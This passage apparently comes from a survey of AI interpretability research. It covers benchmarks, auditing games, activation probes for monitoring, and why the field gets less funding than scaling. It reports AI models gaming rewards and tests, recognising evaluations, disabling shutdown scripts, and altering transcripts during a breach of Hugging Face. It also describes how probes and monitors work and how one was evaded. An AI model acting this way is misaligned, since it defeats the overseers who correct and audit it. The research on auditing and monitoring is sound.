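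MIB also tests how well methods find the features that hold a given variable, such as the carry. Distributed alignment search did best. It trains directions until swapping activations along them gives the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the benchmark, which attracted four teams. Averaging the scores of several circuit methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between samples. Success on one model did not guarantee success on another, as a method that traces whole paths scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5.

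*SAEBench* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity, and on tests such as feature absorption, unlearning and the removal of spurious correlations. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were much better at separating concepts despite their weaker reconstruction.

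A planted mechanism can also show whether a tool reveals more than a person could learn by questioning the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts. A separate language model saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted 90 more.

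| Extra information | No explanation (% correct) | Truthful explanation (% correct) | Misleading explanation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

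When a copy explained itself truthfully, its explanation was more useful than any white-box tool. Otherwise, only gradients and relevance patching (attribution patching with the rules of relevance propagation) gave reliable gains. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores reflect. Knowing whether the rule used a fact explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3% in the SAE and logit-lens scores. The SAE and logit-lens scores mostly reflected which fact the text was about, or nothing relevant.

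The same paper proves a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output provides about the decision beyond the examples and explanation already available. The tool can add at most 10 percentage points if I is 0.02, and nothing if I is 0.

This experiment used simple rules and a small model. Knowing the form of the rule also helped nearly as much as seeing inside the model. A program that saw no activations but assumed the rule was a decision tree predicted 77.1% of decisions when there was no explanation.

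### Networks with nothing to find

A method that finds convincing structure in an untrained network may find it anywhere. Some saliency maps and SAEs have this problem, as earlier sections described. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares such results to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The study tested thousands of small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. Similarly, if none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affects a behaviour and a researcher tests each one at the usual 5% significance level, about seven will seem to matter.

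Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a stated alternative. The default alternative in statistics is the null hypothesis that there is no real effect. Interpretability papers often lack one, and the right choice depends on the claim. To show that training produced a representation, researchers need to compare the trained network with an untrained one, as in the Othello experiments. To show that a particular circuit matters, they need to compare it with random circuits of the same size in the same trained network. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including comparisons with single neurons and with purely behavioural methods, among the field's main weaknesses.

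Interchange interventions also need a null hypothesis. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though the models could not do the task. The nonlinear function that matched the algorithm's variables to the models' activations was flexible enough to supply the algorithm itself, as a powerful probe can. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, such functions can match any network to any algorithm. This is a reason to be cautious about the large gains that Arad and colleagues report from nonlinear matching functions in the MIB competition. Running the winning methods on networks with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from the functions themselves.

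### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams the model that exploits supposed biases in its scoring system. Later researchers used the same model to test natural language autoencoders. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using SAEs, prompts designed to get past the model's defences, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game does not show how much interpretability contributed.

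People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*. They found that black-box tools beat white-box ones, but this result depends heavily on how the agent used the tools. Three black-box techniques, such as supplying the opening words of the model's reply, left the agent's success rate at about 35%, the same as for ordinary conversation. When a second model generated many varied prompts for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

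The agent also failed to use good evidence from white-box tools, so a low score in this kind of test can reflect the investigator as much as the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. SAEs did help with the hidden bias against AI regulation, which the agent found in 8 of 16 runs. Steering models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have.

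Planted flaws may also be unusually easy for white-box tools to detect. *Would this change your answer?* describes a test on behaviours that nobody planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 responses that a function called as randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. When an AI agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names probably caused the mistake. The agent investigated thousands of behaviours this way, running 5 to 15 experiments on each.

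The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. Predictors from two other companies gave the same result. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA explanations stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

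The paper suggests why the same tools had helped in auditing games. Fine-tuning a model to have a quirk often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt, among many equally prominent things. However, the test allowed the tools only to read activations. It excluded steering and activation patching because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

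NLAs might be useful for suggesting ideas for people to check. To test this, the researchers re-examined four published NLA case studies, including the one about unexpected replies in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA findings may still be correct, but a tool for generating ideas should produce better ones than people or models do without it.

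### Do explanations help people?

Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness as a difference:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Experiments with people have produced mixed results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight input features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's formula were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw either model's formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them.

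*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) studied people who were about as accurate as the AI system advising them, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law-school admission test questions. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the benefit. They made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

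Studies of chatbots have found much the same. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness, Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read a language model's explanations worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people were still no more accurate than those who used the search engine. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

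Explanations can reduce misplaced trust if they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with AI advice. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check, people followed bad advice less often. This may also be why sources helped in the chatbot experiment, since readers can check them.

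These experiments used formulas, highlighted words and written reasons, so they do not show how people would use circuits or feature dictionaries. They also do not test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted words showed.

### What a clean result leaves open

Because each test has gaps, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability methods on five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness*: whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions.
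- *Completeness*: how much of the behaviour the named parts account for.
- *Stability*: whether the finding survives new random seeds, small changes in settings and rewording of the prompts.
- *Causal validity*: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific.
- *Human interpretability*: whether people can understand and use the result.

They concede that testing all five is expensive and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

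One measure of completeness is the share of prompts on which replacing the named parts has at least some minimum effect. Suppose the effects on four prompts are 2, 1.5, 0.1 and 0, and the minimum is 0.5. The average effect, 0.9, is above the minimum, but the parts matter on only half the prompts, so something else must produce the behaviour on the others.

Low coverage is most dangerous when researchers are looking for something they hope not to find. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, even though one could be in the other 70%. A team might also check the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malice and miss a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding description. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly what they searched, for example by stating that they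 found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

Auditing games give a rough idea of how much a clean result should lower the estimated probability of a hidden flaw. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. With the best tool in *AuditBench*, the agent found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, and the audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the probability to 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, so a clean result would lower the probability only to about 8% under the same assumptions.

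## Is a complete account of a large network attainable, and do partial accounts help?

An audit that covers only part of a model cannot rule out a flaw in the rest. Some researchers therefore want to reverse-engineer whole networks, an aim they call *ambitious* interpretability. Others pursue *pragmatic* interpretability, which accepts any partial understanding that helps with a concrete task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving to the pragmatic aim, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

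### The case for a complete account

Behavioural tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. If researchers knew every step by which a model produces its actions, they could look for any input that would lead it to sabotage code, including inputs nobody has thought to try. The proofs about permutation networks gave a limited assurance across all inputs, a guaranteed minimum accuracy, but those networks had only one hidden layer.

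Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of a complete account in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives little information, and the combined results can mislead. Interpretability is more like using a debugger, which displays the program's internal state and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao also expects deep understanding to stay useful for longer than findings from trial and error, because someone who knows why a safety method works can predict which changes to a model would break it.

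Gao thinks researchers can track progress towards full understanding with tests of written explanations and circuits like those described earlier. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so the field has to use weaker ones for now. As evidence of progress, he compares the 2022 indirect-object circuit, whose 26 attention heads contain over 1,600 channels, with newer OpenAI circuits that explain behaviours of similar complexity using about six channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained new models from scratch to have such simple circuits, so the comparison does not show that anyone can explain existing models more simply. Gao's next milestone is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.

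Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. If most neurons in existing models have one main function, researchers can study those models directly, using AI agents to run many experiments. He has the least evidence for the largest models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Cammarata's essay describes its only graph from a trillion-parameter model as "a hand-picked slice".

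### Could anyone complete it?

One reply to Gao argues, much as Lillicrap and Kording do, that a large model absorbs too much detail from the world for anyone to understand it fully. A more modest goal would be to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. But being certain of an answer would still require understanding the whole model, to show that nothing elsewhere in it overrides the answer. If strong evidence is enough, this goal is close to the pragmatic one.

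These objections apply less to a thorough account of one type of behaviour, which could still provide better evidence than tests alone.

The neuron counts by inneratom-ai give a rough idea of how the task grows with model size. Across the Gemma 3 family, the 20-fold rise in neurons needed per token came with a 100-fold rise in parameters. In the other three families of non-expert models, the number of neurons needed per token rose by smaller factors, between 1.4 and 6.1. Explaining a single token therefore takes more work in a larger model, though the work may grow more slowly than the model. The counts leave out the connections between neurons, which a full account would also have to cover.

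Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders and a member of the DeepMind team, now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda still expects partial methods to be useful, but more for finding problems than for ruling them out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that he is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

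### Why Google DeepMind changed course

The DeepMind team gave two main reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*: it was disappointed by progress on reverse engineering, and newer models showed behaviours that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising that they are being tested. These behaviours involve large models, long chains of thought and many tool calls, which most existing methods struggle to handle. The team also cited the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the tendency of models to compensate when researchers disable a component.

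The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs. It now thinks this slowed its progress, because nobody could say how much a given reduction in error mattered. It now starts with a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and picks a measurable stand-in, or *proxy task*, such as suppressing that behaviour in a current model. The researchers first try simple methods, including rewriting prompts, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. They develop new methods only if these fail, and aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising.

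Proxy tasks can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they write "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

One commenter on the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical value of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had considered only projects likely to produce practical results within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much the field needs. But the team expects researchers to do more undirected research than its value justifies, because many of them enjoy it most.

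The team describes reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not want it to stop. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on the pragmatic approach and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. If the two approaches are about equally promising, these rough figures support the team's view that an additional researcher would be more useful on the pragmatic side.

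### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the full mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while methods that translate activations into text were making good progress.

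Demand for interpretability had also grown, because Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to explain why. Anthropic also worried that newer models' written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not express and tracing its causes, and also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

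Both teams had worked towards a complete account for years and had better access to large models than most researchers, so the fact that they expect other work to produce results faster is significant evidence. Neither has shown that a complete account is impossible, however.

### The base-rate problem in monitoring

Monitoring is the most developed practical use of partial understanding. A probe can read a model's activations during normal use and flag dangerous requests. But even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare.

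Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of dangerous conversations and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. The table compares this monitor with a stricter one and with a pair that raises an alarm only when both flag a conversation.

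| Monitor | Real alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Two monitors, each with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |

The last row assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If both made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. It is therefore better to use an alarm to trigger a closer look than to punish a user automatically. A second monitor also takes little compute if it examines only the conversations that the first one flags.

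### Probes in Gemini and Claude

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests often resemble legitimate security work, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Another language model could check every prompt, but if it were as capable as the monitored model, it might double the cost. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

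The main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose an attack takes up ten consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt, and each of those tokens scores 5 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.005, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt would probably miss the attack. The researchers' preferred probe calculates a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here is 5. They could have trained the probe on long prompts, but this would have raised training costs more than tenfold.

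They measured error as a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. By this measure, their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined a probe with Flash, using two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is below the lower threshold, the prompt passes.
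- If the score is above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is between the two, Flash decides.

Using Flash's answer for about 8% of cases and the probe's for the rest gave a lower error than using either alone, although the estimates were uncertain. One version of this design cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt.

Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. However, the new designs did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts, and attacks spread over several messages remained hard to detect.

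*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of a similar design for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and a small language model trained as a classifier provides a second check. The researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. At that setting, the probe alone resisted attacks almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Together, the probe and the small classifier could resist attacks better than the Haiku-based classifier while using a hundredth of the computing power. Their errors were also more independent of each other than those of pairs of separate classifiers, and the last row of the table depends on this independence.

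Anthropic also runs monitors based on its tools for translating activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Monitoring for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means satisfying the test that determines a model's reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents. The examples range from copying memorised solutions to reasoning about hidden tests. A stricter definition might exclude some of these and lower the rates.

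False alarms matter much less when the behaviour is this common. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, and a monitor flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest, then 99% of its alarms are correct.

To build the monitor, Goodfire wrote simple examples of code and used the difference between average activations to find a direction associated with cheating. Goodfire then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information for its own later use. Neither passage is about cheating at programming, so the direction seems to represent a broader idea.

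Goodfire says that probes built on this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought. This evidence does not establish the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating. The same direction might also activate when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, or reads about someone else's cheating. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the probes raise false alarms on transcripts where a model discusses cheating but does the work honestly.

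Developers could use such probes to pause a training run or to find tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Penalising a model whenever the probe flags it is riskier, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the probe misses. Henry cites an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over training.

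### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. According to Henry's summary of the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release, the model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test.

The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represented this suspicion. They derived some from simple pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions the misbehaviour returned. The misbehaviour rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings and reached 8–9% at most. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

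This is strong evidence that the original rate was zero partly because the model recognised the tests, but it does not establish how the model would behave in real use. The highest rate comes from the most extreme of several settings, so it probably overstates the typical effect. The DeepMind team also notes that a direction for test awareness might contain concepts related to misbehaviour. Steering could then cause some of the misbehaviour it seems to reveal, although the team doubts that this happened here.

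The steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases, and Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mainly reminded the model of its principles.

The audit illustrates the strengths of the pragmatic approach. Anthropic needed only a rough idea of what the directions represented. The DeepMind team reports that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat despite years of work on them.

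### Investigating incidents

When a model does something harmful, its developers need to know whether it acted deliberately or misunderstood its instructions. Reading its chain of thought may be enough to tell. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The chain of thought suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

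Anthropic has begun to use models' internals to investigate incidents. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team has put significant effort into explaining recent cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context influenced it.

The inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently had no such evidence. AI agents running on an OpenAI benchmark had caused the breach. Henry reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not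 rule out having missed more skilful changes. Henry found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. With access to the model's weights, investigators could have recomputed the activations by running the transcripts through the model again, so they would not have needed saved ones. But rerunning the altered passages in the transcripts would have produced activations for the false text, so a monitor running at the time would have been more useful. Such a monitor might not have needed to read activations at all. OpenAI said that its existing monitor for written reasoning was not running during the incident, and that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been.

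### Learning something new from a model

Partial accounts can also reveal ideas encoded in a model that are new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represented ideas found in its games but not in human games, and kept those that another network could learn from examples. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's move in new positions more often than before.

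Partial understanding has also improved other models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford gives the example of register tokens, which are blank extra positions that image transformers can use to store intermediate results. In both cases, the researchers could test what they had found without explaining the rest of the network. The chess result is limited because it comes from only four players and measures the players' agreement with AlphaZero, not whether they won more games.

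## Why does interpretability receive less money than scaling?

Google and Anthropic now use their partial understanding of their models to help monitor and audit them, but interpretability is still a small field compared with *scaling*, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. Nobody has published a full account of what companies, governments and donors spend on interpretability, so estimates of the gap rely on scattered figures for staff and start-up funding.

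### How large is the gap?

The largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in 2026. Comparing that sum with interpretability funding would exaggerate the gap, because the data centres also answer users' requests and serve cloud customers, and they last for years. Spending on research computing is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, but the leading laboratories do not publish how much of their research computing goes to interpretability.

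Published estimates of interpretability spending are unreliable. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts yearly spending at $75–150 million in one place and $50–100 million in another, without showing how it reached either figure. Even the highest estimate is only 3% of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing in 2024. Rough staffing estimates in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* add up to 130–260 full-time researchers across the pragmatic approach and reverse engineering. OpenAI employs thousands of people, though many of them do not do research.

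Start-ups allow a closer comparison because they usually announce what they raise. Goodfire raised $7 million in its first round in 2024 and $50 million in its second, which it announced in April 2025. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a third round of $150 million in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The table's figure for LangChain comes from TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*, and its figures for Cognition and Crusoe come from AlleyWatch's *The September 20026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026).

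| Start-up | Product | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $207 million in three rounds, 2024–2026 |
| LangChain | Tools for running and testing AI agents | $300 million in one round, November 2026 |
| Cognition | AI agents that write code | At least $1 billion in one round, September 2026 |
| Crusoe | AI data centres | At least $1 billion in one round, September 2026 |

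US start-ups of all kinds raised $27.89 billion in September 2026, according to AlleyWatch. Goodfire's three rounds together equal about 0.7% of that month's total. Start-ups also spend this money on sales and administration, so funding totals indicate investors' expected returns better than they indicate research spending.

### Compute has a more predictable return

Companies can forecast what more computing power will do to a model before they pay for it. A language model's loss follows a *scaling law*, roughly of this form:

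loss = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computing used in the training run, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. With α = 0.05, close to the value OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 11%. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. A manager asking for money can therefore promise a specific reduction in loss, although a lower loss does not guarantee any particular ability or any revenue.

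Interpretability has no such curve. Sharkey and colleagues think the field must solve several open problems before many of its practical benefits arrive. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, describes how DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly, so the explanation was only partial.

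Expectations for interpretability have also become more modest. Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda once saw the field as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and by 2025 saw it as a "high chance of medium big deal". On the later view, interpretability is a safer investment with a smaller possible benefit.

Uncertainty about the results of interpretability research matters more inside AI companies than it does to investors. Within a company, interpretability competes for chips and researchers with scaling, whose results are easier to forecast. Venture capitalists routinely make uncertain bets, so uncertainty alone does not put them off.

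### Customers pay for working products

OpenAI's purchases in 2026 suggest that it expects to earn money by helping businesses use AI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, reports that the company's deployment arm was buying Northslope, which does this work. It was the arm's second purchase since May. In November, OpenAI announced that it would also acquire Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. Customers will pay to put AI to use in their business, and these purchases serve that demand more directly than explaining a model's internal steps would.

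Businesses worry about how AI behaves. LangChain says that more than 7,000 organisations use its product, LangSmith, to run, test or govern agents. But LangSmith doesn't need access to a model's activations, and many customers may find it sufficient.

Some customers might pay for more interpretability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can set firm limits on a model's errors. A supplier that could set such limits would win those customers. But no current method can do this for a large language model, so a company would have to fund years of research before it had anything to sell.

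### Much of the benefit goes to others

Suppose an interpretability project would cost a company $10 million and be worth $30 million to society as a whole. The company would capture only $6 million of that value, perhaps because its products would fail less often. It would lose $4 million on the project, so it declines, and society misses a net gain of $20 million. These numbers are invented, but other kinds of basic research have the same problem.

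Companies could share the cost. If two companies would each receive benefits worth 6, each could pay 5 and gain 1. With three such companies, any two could fund the project, but each would prefer that the other two pay, because it would then gain 6. A government grant of a little over 4 would also persuade a single company to fund the rest.

Interpretability research benefits others besides the company that funds it in at least two ways. Rivals can copy published methods, and Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools for anyone to use. Safety improvements also protect outsiders. When agents running on an OpenAI benchmark broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face suffered much of the harm, but OpenAI was the company that could have installed a better monitor.

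Some of the effects on others are harmful. Barez and colleagues warn that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker write requests the model won't refuse. A full calculation would subtract such harms from the 30.

### Competition makes delay expensive

Suppose a new model will earn its developer 20 a month, and a thorough internal audit would take a month and cost 1 in staff time. If the developer delays release for the audit and permanently loses that month's earnings, the total cost is 21. It is higher if a rival wins customers in the meantime.

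Amodei makes a similar point about countries. If the United States and China reach very powerful AI at the same time, he expects the pressure to "make any slowdown at all essentially impossible".

Most interpretability research, however, does not delay releases. A team can study last year's model while its colleagues train the next one, although it uses chips and people that the company could have used elsewhere. Competition therefore explains rushed audits before a release better than it explains small research teams.

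### Progress is hard to measure

A company that trains a better model can report its scores on tests that customers and investors recognise, but interpretability has few such tests. Barez and colleagues point out that developers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compare reconstruction and sparsity, while people who search for circuits compare coverage, faithfulness or speed, so an improvement reported by one group means little to the other. In their view, researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model makes it safer.

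Impressive findings can also fail to hold up on closer inspection. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a clear pattern. When the researchers used sentences from another dataset, the pattern vanished and the same neuron responded to different kinds of text. A manager who funded work because of the original finding would have had no warning that it would not hold on other data.

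The size of the funding gap doesn't show whether interpretability deserves a larger budget. Uncertain returns and weak demand would keep spending low even if more research were a poor use of society's money. Benefits to outsiders and competitive pressure are reasons to think that companies spend too little. Poor measurement could lead companies to spend too much or too little, because it makes both good and bad projects hard to recognise.

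### Amodei's case for urgent investment

Amodei argues that interpretability does receive less money than scaling. He thinks nobody can stop AI development, but people can change the order in which things happen, and he wants interpretability to mature before AI becomes extremely powerful.

Amodei's main reason is that many of AI's risks are hard to manage without seeing inside the model. A deceptive model might behave well whenever someone tests it, so he compares behavioural testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. Misuse is also hard to prevent, because developers can discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trying them. Seeing the model's internals clearly might let them block whole classes of attack and determine what dangerous knowledge it has.

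The essay compares the goal to an MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, train it further to correct them, and scan it again. Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

If those dates are right, interpretability would come too late, so he proposed speeding it up and gaining time. He asked more academics to join the field and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He also supported rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but thought it too early to require particular tests. Limits on chip exports to China might give the United States a lead of one or two years, and it could use some of that time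 to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

He also made a commercial argument to competitors. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win customers, especially in industries that value explanations, so rivals that disliked this should invest in it too. In the earlier example's terms, he was trying to convince them that they could capture more than 6.

The essay gives a good reason to want results soon but weaker evidence that money would produce them. Amodei writes that the 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet are a small fraction of the total, since even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If researchers lack a method that can find the rest, a larger budget may mostly produce more incomplete sets of features. A two-year delay would also move the 2027 date only to 2029, which is still short of the five years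 at the low end of his range.

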